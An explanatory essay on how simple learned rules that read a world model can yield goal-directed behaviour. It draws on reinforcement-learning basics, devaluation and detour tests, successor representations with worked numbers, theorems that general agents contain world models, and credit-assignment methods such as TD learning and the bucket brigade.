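# How simple rules and world models produce goal-directed behaviour in learned agents

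## Rules, world models and the tests for goal-directed behaviour

A learned agent is an animal, person, robot or computer program whose way of acting comes largely from experience. Much of what such agents learn seems to take the form of rules that specify what to do in a given situation. These rules don't specify an outcome, yet agents that appear to follow them find food, get home and work their way round obstacles. Psychologists argued for decades, mostly over rats in mazes, about how such rules could produce behaviour that seems goal-directed, and roboticists and machine-learning researchers later took up the question. One possible answer is that the rules use more than current sensory input. If an agent has a rich model of what has happened, what is hidden and what will probably come next, even a crude rule that uses the model can produce behaviour that looks like the pursuit of a goal.

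### The vocabulary, in one room

One example is a baby on the floor of a room with a juice pouch somewhere in it. The pouch may be in plain view, behind the baby, or in a closed cupboard. The example works equally well for a small robot with a gripper, and some of the definitions are easier to apply to the robot because someone built and trained it.

The baby or the robot is the agent, because it senses and acts. The room, the cupboard and the pouch make up its environment. We choose where to draw the boundary between the two. Sutton and Barto, whose textbook on reinforcement learning supplies most of the standard definitions, describe an agent that only monitors a robot's battery and sends commands to the robot's control system. The rest of the robot is part of that agent's environment.

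A policy is the mapping from an agent's inputs or internal state to its actions. For example, an agent that reaches when a pouch is in view and looks around otherwise has a policy, though a poor one. Some policies are lookup tables and others run a long search before every move, so having a policy does not indicate how sophisticated an agent is. A rule is a learned tendency to take or favour an action when a condition holds. One policy can contain many rules, some of which may conflict.

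Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, without showing the robot the right movement. At each step the robot receives a number, the reward (say 1 when the gripper closes on the pouch and 0 otherwise), and the training procedure strengthens or weakens the robot's tendency to repeat what it just did. Sutton and Barto write that the agent's sole objective is to maximise total reward over the long run. That fairly describes the problem the designers have set, but it would be a guess about what the trained robot pursues. The rules the robot learned from reward might favour juice pouches, shiny objects or the left-hand side of the room.

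Opening the cupboard door earns the robot nothing. Juice often follows, though, and a value estimate captures this: it is a learned prediction of the total reward that will follow from a state or an action. The usual total counts later rewards for less, multiplying by a discount γ for each step of delay:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot needs three actions: pull the door, extend the arm and close the gripper. The value is 1 when the gripper is around the pouch and one action remains, 0.9 a step earlier, and 0.81 in front of the shut door. A robot that picks the action with the highest value will pull the door, even though pulling doors has never earned a reward directly.

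A world model is whatever in an agent predicts unobserved parts of its environment or the results of its actions. The baby uses one when it turns away and still expects the pouch to be there, and the robot uses one when it predicts that pulling the handle will open the door. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint survey of more than 400 works, found that computer-vision researchers often use the term for a video or 3D generator, while reinforcement-learning researchers use it for a learned model of how states change, which an agent can use to imagine futures before acting. According to the survey, the common core is predicting the next state from the current state and an action.

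Planning means choosing an action by forming possible action sequences and evaluating their predicted results. A robot is planning if it predicts the results of "turn round and reach" and "open the cupboard and reach", scores them and carries out the better sequence. A robot that follows the rule "if the model places the pouch behind you, turn round" uses a model but isn't planning, because it doesn't compare possible action sequences.

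Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Habits with Rule-Guided Active Inference*, built a system that combines rules with a world model. Each rule pairs a condition with an action and has a confidence between 0 and 1. The condition consists of a prototype situation, stored in the world model's compressed code, and a mode such as "cautious". The rule fires when the model's current estimate of the situation is close enough to the prototype and the mode matches. For example, a driving agent brakes when the car ahead is very close and the mode is cautious. If several rules match, the system takes a vote weighted by closeness and confidence. If none match, it plans by simulating ahead with its world model. The researchers wanted to predict human behaviour, including basketball players' movements and car-following. Their system is good evidence that rules can make useful use of a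 world model's state. Because they built the rules into the design, however, it provides no evidence that an ordinary neural network would develop the same arrangement without being made to.

The term "model-free" causes a lot of confusion. Sutton and Barto use it for methods that learn by trial and error, in contrast to methods that use a model to plan. The label describes how somebody built or trained the agent, which doesn't always settle what the agent contains. An agent that is just a table with one stored number for each situation and action holds no predictions about what leads to what. But a large network with memory, trained only on reward in the juice room, may well develop an internal signal that tracks where the pouch was last visible, because that signal leads to more juice. This can happen even though nobody programmed the signal. Researchers have reported planning inside some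 model-free agents, so finding out whether a particular one contains a world model requires examining it.

### Two tests

Psychologists use "goal-directed" narrowly, for behaviour that changes appropriately when the value of its outcome, or the route to it, changes. Researchers can test for it by changing either one and checking whether the behaviour adjusts. A habit, by contrast, is a learned response that persists when its outcome is no longer wanted.

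The first test changes the value of the outcome. The baby tastes, in another room, that the juice has turned bitter, and is then put back in front of the cupboard. The standard form in animal work is the outcome-devaluation experiment, in which researchers make a food unattractive and then check whether the animal still works for it. The second test keeps the juice the same and changes the route to it. The baby watches somebody move the pouch from the left-hand cupboard to the right-hand one. In both tests, only the first attempts after the change count, because trial and error alone will correct almost anything given enough further tries.

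A pure reflex responds to neither change. If a straw on the lips triggers sucking, the baby will suck regardless of what it has learned about the juice. If the pouch is elsewhere, no straw touches the baby's lips, so the reflex isn't triggered.

Habits often work well in ordinary life. Drummond and Niv (2024) point out that they can depend very finely on local stimuli, so a person can walk home out of habit and still turn left at the correct intersection. People acquired those habits because the actions kept leading to good outcomes. But after moving house, the same person may take the turn to the old address. In the juice room, a baby with a strong habit of going to the left-hand cupboard crawls there even when it will not drink the juice, and even after watching the pouch go to the right.

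A planner can pass both tests on the first attempt, provided its model has been updated with the change. Sutton and Barto show why with a rat in a small maze. The rat turns left or right twice, and each route ends in a box with its own reward: 0 for left-left, 4 for left-right, 2 for right-left and 3 for right-right. A rat that stores only a value for each turn has learned that left at the start is worth 4, so it goes left. If an experimenter then places it directly in the left-right box, where it finds that the reward has fallen to 1, its stored value for the first left turn stays at 4 because it has not walked from the start to the changed box. It may need many runs to lower that value. After the same discovery, a rat with a model of the maze can calculate that the left branch now offers at most 1 while the right branch still offers 3, so on its next run it turns right twice.

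An agent can pass one test and fail the other. If it has stored where each action eventually leads but none of the steps between, it can respond at once to bitter juice but will fail when somebody blocks the door. The change in each test has to be one that training did not cover. If the baby has often been full in the presence of juice, it may have learned the rule "when full, ignore pouches". Filling it up before the test then shows only that its rules can depend on how full it is. A pass is therefore most convincing when the change is new and the agent could have worked out the right response only by combining things it learned separately.

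### Why looking purposeful proves little

A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees through cold nights and open windows by following one rule, which is to switch on the heater when the temperature falls below 20. Somebody who saw only the temperature record might think the device had a goal and persisted in reaching it, but it fails both tests for goal-directed behaviour. If someone rewires the switch to drive a cooler, the thermostat will keep chilling a cold room. If the household leaves for a month and nobody needs the warmth, it will keep heating until somebody moves the dial.

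Harry Klopf, the Air Force scientist whose ideas prompted Sutton and Barto's research, thought that systems which try to maximise something differ in kind from systems which seek an equilibrium, and that the latter were the wrong place to look for intelligence. His distinction has some merit, but it does not justify inferring goals from behaviour, because a training process that maximises reward can still produce a policy as simple as the thermostat's if such a policy earns all the available reward.

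In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Herbert Simon describes an ant crossing a beach on its way home. Drawn on paper, its path is a series of crooked segments with an underlying direction, and it could pass for a skier's track on a rocky slope or a student's search for a proof. The ant has a general sense of where home lies and deals with each obstacle as it meets it. Simon then imagines a machine of the same size with a few rules, such as taking steep slopes at an angle and going round whatever it cannot climb, and asks how different its behaviour would be. His hypothesis is that the ant is simple and that most of the complexity in its path comes from the beach. He treats this as an empirical claim, to be tested by seeing how much of the behaviour a few simple properties can explain. Because such a simple ant doesn't look far ahead, it is easy to trap in a long detour.

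Simon then extends his argument from the ant to people. He counts a person's stored memory less as part of the person than as part of the environment to which the person adapts. On this view, a world model plays the same role for an agent as the beach does for the ant. Simple rules applied to a richly structured memory will produce complicated behaviour, and an observer who sees only the behaviour cannot tell how much of its apparent purpose comes from the rules and how much from the memory.

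### Hull, Tolman and Brooks

In *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms* (1930), the Yale psychologist Clark Hull tried to explain foresight using only stimulus-response connections. Each event in a sequence provokes a response in the animal, and each response produces a bodily sensation that arrives at about the same time as the next event. After some repetitions, the sensation alone can trigger the next response. The first event is then enough to start the whole chain of responses, and the animal carries what Hull called "a kind of replica of this world segment". The chain can also run faster than the events, so if the last event is harmful and the last response is flight, the animal flees before the harm arrives. The responses in the middle serve only to trigger later ones, so they can shrink to almost nothing. Hull saw them as a rudimentary form of thought.

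Hull explained purpose by a stimulus that persists through the whole sequence, such as hunger. Because hunger is present at every step, it becomes connected to every response, and Hull supposed that these connections grow stronger towards the end. In his worked example, with numbers chosen for illustration, the next response in line gets 2 units of push from the preceding sensation and 2 from hunger, 4 in all. The final response gets 5 from hunger alone, so it wins and the steps between drop out. The account is limited because the chain records only one sequence. A baby that has always gone to the left-hand cupboard gets there sooner, but learns nothing about how to reach the right-hand one. Even so, Hull had sketched how stimulus-response rules might build a small inner model.

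Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, held that rats learn the layout of a maze. The best-known evidence for this view was latent learning. As Sutton and Barto recount, Blodgett in 1929 let rats run a maze without food and later put food in the goal box, and the rats rapidly caught up with others that had found food there all along. No food had strengthened the correct turns in the first stage, so the rats must have learned something else. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues credit Tolman with the idea that goal-directed behaviour relies on an internal model, and they see the same distinction at the centre of the modern split between model-based and model-free methods. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, thinks that such accounts read too much into Tolman. On his reading, the "cognitive map" was a metaphor for the causes of behaviour, and Tolman never left behaviourism and hardly mentioned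 the maps in the last twelve years of his career. Even critics in the 1950s who complained that the maps were metaphors conceded that the experiments were a problem for stimulus-response theorists such as Hull, but the experiments did not establish what a map in a rat would consist of.

Robotics had its own version of the quarrel in the 1980s. Planning robots such as Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s, kept a central description of their surroundings, searched it for a sequence of actions that would reach a stated goal, and then carried out those actions. Rodney Brooks at MIT thought this approach was slow and fragile outside tidy rooms. He built robots with no central model, using layers of simple reactions instead. One layer steers away from obstacles, another wanders, a third heads for something of interest, and higher layers can override lower ones.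 Brooks argued that a robot has little need for a stored picture of the room while it can look at the room again. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, collected empty drink cans from the offices, which suggests that fetching does not require a map. But looking again does not help when a pouch is behind a shut door, or when the robot must choose between two cupboards that it last saw open yesterday. In those cases the robot needs either a rule that happens to fit or an internal representation of what its camera cannot see.

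Both disputes set rules against models, so we learn little from either about agents that have both. How much can rules do without any planning when they use the output of a good model? How does learning build such rules when reward only strengthens or weakens what has just happened? And do goals form gradually out of the rules, so that an agent that began by reaching for any pouch in view comes to pursue juice in a way that would pass both tests?

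## What a simple rule can do when it reads a model of past, present and future

A rule can respond only to the information in its condition. With a world model, that information can include where the pouch went a minute ago, what is behind the cupboard door, and what the camera will show after a left turn. The AI alignment writer Thane Ruthenis (2022) built a small formal framework on this observation in *Convergence Towards World-Models*, a LessWrong blog post with no theorems or experiments. The framework is useful here mainly because it describes reflexes and planning in the same format.

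### Rules over a cross-temporal model

Ruthenis represents the environment as a causal graph, which is a set of variables (nodes) joined by arrows that run from causes to effects. In the juice room, the nodes might include the position of the pouch, whether the cupboard door is open and whether the gripper is closed. Time moves in steps. At each step, every node takes a new value that depends on its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The symbols below are a simple reconstruction from Ruthenis's prose, so the letters may differ from those in the post:

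xᵢ(t + 1) = fᵢ(values at time t of the parents of i)

The agent observes some nodes, sets others by acting, and receives a score that depends on what Ruthenis calls the reward nodes. A cross-temporal model X is the set of values of the nodes over a period, for example from an hour ago to a minute from now:

X = {xᵢ(t) for every node i and every time t in the period}

For a real agent these values are estimates, and some will be wrong. A slice is any part of X. "The pouch was on the table at noon, and the door is shut now" describes a slice with two entries. A rule, which Ruthenis calls a heuristic, pairs a condition C on one slice S with settings for a slice A of the agent's actions:

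if C(S), then set A

S can cover the past, the present and the future, but A can't include past actions. Several rules can run at once if they set different action nodes, as when one turns the robot's camera while another drives its wheels. Ruthenis states the condition in reverse, so the rule checks whether a preferred state holds and acts if it doesn't. The two forms are logically equivalent, but Ruthenis's makes it easier to see that the rule is similar to a thermostat, except that it can also correct a departure from the preferred state that hasn't happened yet.

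Ruthenis argues that an agent needs a model when its actions are causally distant from its reward. Suppose the reward depends on one node having a particular value. If the agent can set that node directly, it needs no other information. If its action is one arrow away, the result also depends on the node's other parents. For example, closing the gripper gets juice only if the pouch is between the fingers. If there is another node in between, the action takes two steps to affect the reward node. The agent then has to consider the middle node's other parents now and the reward node's other parents one step later, which depend on their own parents now. If every node has three parents and no two nodes share one, the best action depends on 2 other present values at a distance of one arrow, 8 at two arrows and 26 at three. Ruthenis calls this widening set a "causality cone".

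The cone is often much narrower in practice, because causes cancel out or can be summarised. A robot can predict that a door will open without tracking every screw in the hinge. Ruthenis expects useful rules to refer to high-level objects like the door.

Ruthenis supposes that an agent's model starts with the nodes that the agent can observe and set, then grows outwards one link at a time. A model that extends k links can predict the next step only for nodes within k − 1 links, because it lacks some of the parents of its outermost nodes. Each further step of prediction loses another link, so a rule about the distant future needs a model that covers a lot of the present.

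A bigger model also allows far more possible conditions. With ten visible yes-or-no variables, a condition could refer to any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups of variables. If the agent adds ten hidden variables and keeps estimates of all twenty at three different moments, the number rises to 2⁶⁰, about a billion billion. Some of the possible rules are very good, but the agent has to find them among the useless ones as it learns.

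### From reflex to search in one format

A robot might have only one rule, which is to close its gripper when something touches the inside. Here S contains only what the robot senses now, and A is a fixed movement. Ruthenis treats such an instinctive reaction as the degenerate case of a rule. With this rule, the robot gets juice only when somebody puts a pouch in its gripper.

A rule can also depend on something the robot can't see, such as "if the pouch is in the left-hand cupboard, open the left-hand cupboard." The camera shows only two shut doors, so the pouch's location has to come from the model, which has kept an estimate of it since somebody put the pouch away. Ruthenis compares this to an image classifier, which works back from pixels to whether there was a dog in front of the camera. The rule is no more complicated than the gripper reflex, but if the robot has a matching rule for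 the right-hand cupboard and sees somebody move the pouch there, it will open the correct door on its first attempt.

A rule can also use a predicted future, such as "if the model predicts that a movement will bring juice into view, make that movement". Suppose the robot has eight headings and can turn from any one to any other in a single movement. Rules with fixed movements would need 64 entries, one for each combination of present heading and estimated pouch position, whereas the single predictive rule covers them all. With one more rule, "if juice is in view, reach for it", the robot will find and fetch a pouch that starts behind it. Most observers would say it was looking for the juice, although neither rule includes having the juice as an outcome.

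The robot still isn't planning, because it doesn't compare sequences of movements. If the pouch is in a locked cupboard and the key is across the room, the rule never fires, because no single movement will bring the pouch into view.

The locked cupboard calls for a rule whose action part is a search. If the pouch isn't in the gripper, the rule searches the model for a series of movements that ends with it there, and carries out that series. Ruthenis's format allows this because the action part can be a constant, a lookup table or an algorithm, including one that searches for actions that will set particular nodes to particular values at particular times. The search may cover only one region of the model. Ruthenis's example is a chess grandmaster whose chess rules refer only to the current game. One rule may match a pattern that spans the opponent's past moves and likely next moves, and supply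 a memorised reply, while another may search for a winning line.

All of these rules except the reflex adapt when somebody moves the pouch in front of the robot. But none of them makes the robot stop when the juice loses its value, because they refer to the pouch and not to how good the juice is. Even the search would still find an efficient route to the juice. So having a model, or even searching one, isn't enough to make behaviour goal-directed in the psychologists' sense. The robot could pass the devaluation test if its model recorded the juice's current value and its rules used it, for instance by scoring each sequence in the search by the current value of its result.

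### When the prediction depends on the choice

Rules about the future are circular. The model can't predict where the pouch will be in ten seconds without assuming what the robot will do in that time, but the rule uses that prediction to choose what the robot will do. Assuming a particular next movement settles only the first step, and the result may also depend on later movements. Ruthenis admits that this makes the definition technically incoherent and offers two ways around the problem.

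One option is a "placeholder future", which the model computes by assuming that the agent does nothing or takes some default action. This works well for preventing unwanted events. If the model predicts that the pouch will roll off the table while the robot stands still, a rule can make the robot catch it. Standing still is a poor default for evaluating actions that help only when another action follows. If the robot pulls the cupboard door and then stands still, it gets no juice, so the pull looks useless. If the default is to reach for any pouch in view, the same model predicts that the pull will lead to a reach and then to juice.

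Reinforcement learning has an exact counterpart. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) describes values calculated on the assumption that the agent will follow a fixed baseline policy after its present choice. That assumption is usually false, because the agent goes on to depart from the baseline. But if the values are accurate for the baseline, an agent that always takes the action with the highest value does at least as well on average as the baseline would. The agent can still miss better behaviour, as it does with the cupboard door.

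In Ruthenis's other solution, one rule's choice determines the predicted future that another rule checks. Suppose one rule sends the robot straight towards the cupboard, and the model predicts a collision with a chair. Another rule can then change the path to go round the chair. But each correction also changes the prediction. If the detour takes the robot away from the cupboard, the first rule may change the path back, and the two rules can keep undoing each other's changes.

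Ruthenis settles such conflicts with weights. Rules gain weight as they earn credit for reward (the next section describes how), and the heavier rule gets priority more often. Ruthenis gives no exact formula. In a simple version, the heavier rule always wins, so a chair-avoiding rule with weight 5 beats a go-straight rule with weight 3. In another, each rule's chance of winning is proportional to its weight, so the avoiding rule wins five times out of eight on average. Gong and colleagues' driving agent uses a weighted vote, which is a related but more developed method.

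Weights determine which rule the agent follows when rules conflict, but they summarise past reward. If juice turns bitter, the rule for fetching it keeps its old weight, and the agent will keep following that rule until it has fetched the bitter juice a few times. To respond at once, the agent needs to store where its actions lead separately from what each result is worth.

### The successor representation in numbers

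The successor representation is one way to do this. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced it and showed that an agent can learn it with the same step-by-step method that learns value estimates. It consists of a table M with a row for each state the agent might start from and a column for each state it might visit. The entry is the expected number of visits, with later visits counting for less. A separate list w holds what each state is worth. The value estimates are then

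V = Mw

which means that, for each starting state, the agent multiplies the expected visits to every state by that state's worth and adds up the results.

M summarises a more basic table, T, which holds the probability of going from each state to each other state in one step under the agent's current policy. Multiplying T by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, and so on. *Reward Bases* (2024) gives a short derivation, which writes the usual discounted total for all starting states at once:

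V = w + γTw + γ²T²w + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)w

The part in brackets is M. I is the identity table, which counts the agent's presence in its starting state. The sum behaves like the ordinary series 1 + a + a² + …, which equals 1/(1 − a) when a is between 0 and 1, so

M = (I − γT)⁻¹

Suppose an agent has to choose between two corridors. Corridor L leads in one step to a juice room worth 10, and corridor R leads in one step to a water room worth 1. The trial ends in either room, and γ is 0.9. Nothing lies two steps ahead, so M is just I + γT:

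| Starting from | L | R | Juice room | Water room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Juice room | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Water room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The corridors themselves are worth nothing, so V(L) = 0.9 × 10 = 9 and V(R) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The agent's only rule is to take the corridor with the higher V, and it goes left. (Some researchers start counting visits at the next state. In that convention M is T(I − γT)⁻¹ and the two values are 10 and 1, but the agent makes the same choice.)

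Now the agent finds, while in the juice room, that the juice has become worthless. It changes one number in w from 10 to 0. V(L) becomes 0.9 × 0 = 0, V(R) is still 0.9, and the agent goes right on its next trial. An agent with the same rule but only stored values still has 9 for the left corridor, so it goes left. If each trip moves the stored value halfway towards what the agent has just found, the value falls to 4.5, 2.25, 1.125 and then 0.56, so the agent goes left four times before it switches.

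Suppose instead that the juice is still worth 10, but builders swap the far ends of the corridors while the agent watches. L now leads to the water room and R to the juice room, so the correct values are 0.9 for L and 9 for R. The old M still has 0.9 in the juice column of row L, so it gives V(L) = 9, and the agent goes left and finds water. M doesn't record the single steps that produced its totals, so an agent that learns M only from its own trips can't use what it saw the builders do.

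How the model divides the world into states matters. Suppose its states are places, and the builders leave the corridors alone but carry the juice to the room at the end of R and the water to the room at the end of L. T hasn't changed, so the agent needs only to update w, and the old M correctly gives 0.9 for L and 9 for R. So moving a pouch between cupboards, which looks like a change of route, can be easy for a successor representation that tracks places.

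Russek and colleagues simulated the same contrast in grid versions of Tolman's mazes. In one task, the agent explored at random, and then the researchers repeatedly put it on a square with a reward so that it learned the reward was there. Although it had never walked there for the reward, its M and w together gave the shortest path on the first test. In a detour task, the researchers placed a barrier on the learned route and repeatedly put the agent on the square beside it. This corrected the row of M for that square but not the rows for squares nearer the start. Back at the start, the agent headed for the barrier. The researchers report that no choice of learning parameters prevents this failure. Later experiments with people looked for the same pattern of successes and failures.

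An agent can get past the barrier by storing T and recalculating M before each choice, and the researchers' simulated agent did so at the first attempt. This version still has a weakness, because T describes where the agent's old policy took it. Suppose corridor R has a side door to a cake cupboard, and the agent has always walked past it. Row R then has 0 in the cake column, so when the agent learns that the cake is now worth 20, its value for R rises by 0 × 20 = 0. The researchers tested this by rewarding one place and then putting a larger reward elsewhere, and the agent kept heading for the smaller one. A third design replayed remembered steps between trials and assumed the best available next action instead of the one the agent had taken. It solved this task too after 10,000 replayed steps. With too little replay, it could still handle changes in worth, but not the barrier.

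### The cost of search

A full search passes both the devaluation test and the route test, but it has to run every possible sequence of actions through the model. Two corridors give only two sequences. With 4 possible actions at each step, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of 10 steps and about 1.1 trillion of 20 steps. If the outcome of an action is uncertain, each sequence also needs several runs.

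A planner can save a lot of this work because many sequences pass through the same states. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate for every state from the estimates for the states that can follow it. The number of calculations in one sweep is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For 4 actions and 100 states that is about 40,000, so ten sweeps take about 400,000, well below the number needed to check a million sequences. But if the robot and the pouch can each be in any of 100 places, there are 10,000 joint states and a single sweep needs about 400 million calculations. A planner can also search only from the present state and use learned value estimates to choose which branches to follow, which has worked very well in Go.

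With a successor representation, most of the computation happens before the agent has to choose. To value one state, the agent multiplies a row of M by w, which takes 100 multiplications in a room with 100 states. It has to store a number for every pair of states, 10,000 in this case. Carvalho and colleagues describe the trade-off in terms of the questions an agent can answer. An agent with a model of single steps can answer almost any question about the future, given enough computing time, while stored predictions let it answer a few questions with little computation. With a successor representation, the agent can estimate well how values would change if a state were worth more, provided its later choices would stay much the same, but it estimates poorly how they would change if a door were shut.

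### Whether the complexity has only moved

The corridor agent used the same rule in every version. Depending on what supplied V, it adapted at once, adapted after four wasted trips or walked into a barrier. Flexible behaviour therefore doesn't require a complicated rule, because the flexibility can be in the model. One might object that the rule looks simple only because all the difficulty has been moved into M, T or the search. Simon's view of memory as part of the environment is open to the same objection, since it leaves unexplained how the memory came to have such a helpful structure.

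I think most of this objection is right. Learning T or M is hard, and an account that took the model for granted would explain little about where intelligent behaviour comes from. But the location of the complexity still matters in practice. When the juice lost its worth, one change in w corrected the value of every state that led to it. As Carvalho and colleagues point out, a local change in the environment usually requires only a local change in a model of single steps, while stored values depend on long stretches of the future and need correcting in many places. Several rules can also share one model. Once the robot updates its estimate of the pouch's position, the rules for looking, driving and reaching can all use it without separate retraining.

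There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that a capable agent could do without a complex world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that are given a goal, which may be a long sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences. It proves that if an agent does well enough on all goals up to a certain length, its choices are enough to reconstruct the probability of each outcome of each action in each state.

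The proof works by asking the agent to bet. Suppose a sticky cupboard door opens on 70% of pulls. Give the agent a choice: press a green button and then get at most k openings in twenty pulls, or press a red button and then get more than k. A competent agent presses the button for the likelier result. As k rises, its choice switches from red to green at around 14, and 14 out of 20 is 70%. The agent never has to report a probability, and nobody has to look inside it. If p is the true probability, n is the greatest number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

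√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101, so agents that can pursue longer goals must contain more accurate information about their surroundings. Richens and colleagues also proved that the theorem does not hold for agents that optimise only the immediate outcome of their next action. Nobody can extract a useful model from the choices of such an agent, however good it is, so the theorem allows for reflexes without models.

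The theorem assumed that the agent never chooses at random and can observe its environment completely. Neither assumption fits the juice room very well. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions and showed that a smaller set of goals is enough. An agent that randomises still has to learn its environment, although randomising makes the reconstruction less accurate.

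A robot that has only learned to fetch juice hasn't shown competence at a wide range of goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent falls short on the set of goals in question, one can construct a false model under which the same behaviour would count as competent, so behaviour alone can't identify the true model. According to the paper, general agents are likely to be nearly optimal only at critical steps, such as a doorway that every route passes through. The paper gives guarantees for those parts of the model. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers agents that maximise a reward over many steps, and measures how much information about the world their policies contain when that information is incomplete. The juice robot may therefore have a good model of cupboard doors but almost no model of the rest of the room.

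These theorems concern how much information a policy contains, not how the agent organises it. A policy could combine simple rules with one shared model, or it could scatter the same information across an enormous collection of special cases. Quanta Magazine reported in September 2025 that generative AI systems appeared to learn "bags of heuristics", or many disconnected rules of thumb, instead of a unified world model. In some systems, the rules and the model are hard to tell apart. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers also use "world model" for models that predict future observations and actions together, and in such a system one network may produce both the expected view and the next movement.

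Where the distinction applies, an experiment could detect it. A researcher might change the robot's internal estimate of the pouch's position from the left-hand cupboard to the right-hand one and alter nothing else. If the robot's rules share that estimate, it should look and drive to the right and open the right-hand door, without further training. If each movement depends on its own set of cues, the change should affect only one or two movements, and the robot should reach into the wrong cupboard or look one way while driving the other.

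## How reward strengthens rules, one step at a time

Reward usually arrives after the actions that earned it. Before the robot grips the pouch and receives its reward of 1, it has opened a cupboard door and may also have bumped a chair and turned its camera twice. Credit assignment means working out which computations or actions to strengthen. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to Marvin Minsky in 1961. They found that researchers agree on the idea informally but have not settled on a mathematical definition of credit. Most methods use value estimates as a stand-in, which can mislead. In the survey's simplest example, only the agent's first move affects whether it will be rewarded, yet after a good first move every later action also has a high value.

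### Value spreads backwards

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, updates a value estimate after every step, without waiting for the final result:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent just left, s′ is the state it reached, r is the reward it received on the way, and α is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the TD error, which is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, made up of the reward and the estimated value of the new state.

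Suppose the robot always pulls the door, extends its arm and closes its gripper, and only the last action earns a reward of 1. All values start at 0, α is 0.5, and there is no discount (γ = 1). The robot updates the states in the order it leaves them:

| After episode | Door shut | Door open | Gripper around pouch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

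In the first episode, pulling the door leads to a state worth 0, so the robot learns nothing from it. Only the last state's value changes, rising from 0 to 0.5, halfway to 1. In the second episode, the open door leads to a state worth 0.5, so the open door's value rises to 0.25. The shut door's value first rises in the third episode. With more training, all three values approach 1.

Many agents use the same TD error to strengthen or weaken the action they just took. In this arrangement, called actor-critic, the actor learns the policy and the critic learns the values. In the first episode the errors are 0, 0 and 1, so only closing the gripper becomes more likely. In the second they are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and in the third 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The robot therefore begins learning the last action first, then each earlier one in turn. A half-trained robot may be good at grasping a pouch in front of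 it but still have no tendency to open cupboards.

A Monte Carlo method instead waits until the episode ends, then moves every estimate towards the total reward that actually followed. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, illustrates the difference with a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive and gets stuck in traffic. After 25 minutes, the commuter expects the drive to take another 25, for a total of 50. A TD learner can already revise the original estimate towards 50, while a Monte Carlo learner has to wait until the drive is over.

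### Strengthening actions directly

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself, and the simplest of them needs no value estimates. After an episode, it makes this change for each action the agent took:

θ ← θ + αG∇ln π(a | s, θ)

θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in state s, and G is the total reward that followed. The ∇ term is the direction in which to change θ so that the action becomes more likely. In words, the agent becomes more likely to repeat what it did, in proportion to how much reward came afterwards.

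Suppose the robot has one adjustable preference for pulling the door and another for driving away, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. With α = 1, one pull followed by a reward of 1 raises the probability of pulling to 0.73, and a second raises it to 0.82. The increases get smaller because the size of each change depends on 1 − π, the probability that the robot would have done something else.

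The formula contains no term for why the robot acted. If the robot pulled the left-hand door partly because its world model placed the pouch there and partly because the handle was shiny, the update strengthens both influences. Each weight changes according to how much it affected the probability of the action, even if its feature had nothing to do with the juice. Pignatelli and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, structural credit assignment, and leave it out of their survey.

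Most versions subtract a baseline from G, often the agent's own value estimate. The agent then strengthens an action only if G was higher than expected, and weakens it if G was lower. The baseline makes learning much less noisy without changing its average direction.

### Rules that pay their suppliers

In both methods above, a "rule" is a pattern in a table or a set of weights. John Holland at the University of Michigan worked with explicit if-then rules. His classifier systems contain many of these rules, which read and post messages. A rule's condition can refer to messages from the environment and from other rules. Each rule also has a number called its strength. Holland's *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (1985) describes how those strengths change.

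When several rules match the current messages, each makes a bid, and only the highest bidders act. The bid is

b = c × r × s

where s is the rule's strength, r is its specificity (how many details its condition fixes), and c is a small constant such as 1/8. A winning rule loses the amount of its bid, which goes to the rules that posted the messages it matched. Holland compares the rules to middlemen in an economy, who buy from suppliers and sell to consumers. When reward arrives from outside, the rules active at that moment share it.

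Suppose three rules pull the door, extend the arm and close the gripper, and each rule's message helps trigger the next. Each rule starts with a strength of 20 and bids a quarter of its strength, and a successful grasp earns the gripper rule 10. In the first run, the door rule gives up 5 and receives 5 from the arm rule, and the arm rule receives 5 from the gripper rule. The gripper rule gives up 5 and receives 10, so the strengths become 20, 20 and 25. After the second run they are 20, 21.25 and 28.75, and after the third about 20.3, 23.1 and 31.6. Credit reaches the door rule on the third run, as it did with TD learning.

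This is no coincidence. If every rule in a single chain bids the same fraction k of its strength, a rule's new strength is

s + payoff + ks′ − ks = s + k[payoff/k + s′ − s]

where s′ is the strength of the next rule. That is the TD update without a discount, with k as the learning rate. Sutton, in the 1988 paper that set out TD methods, listed the bucket brigade as a similar method and traced the idea back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, which corrected its evaluation of each position by comparing it with the next.

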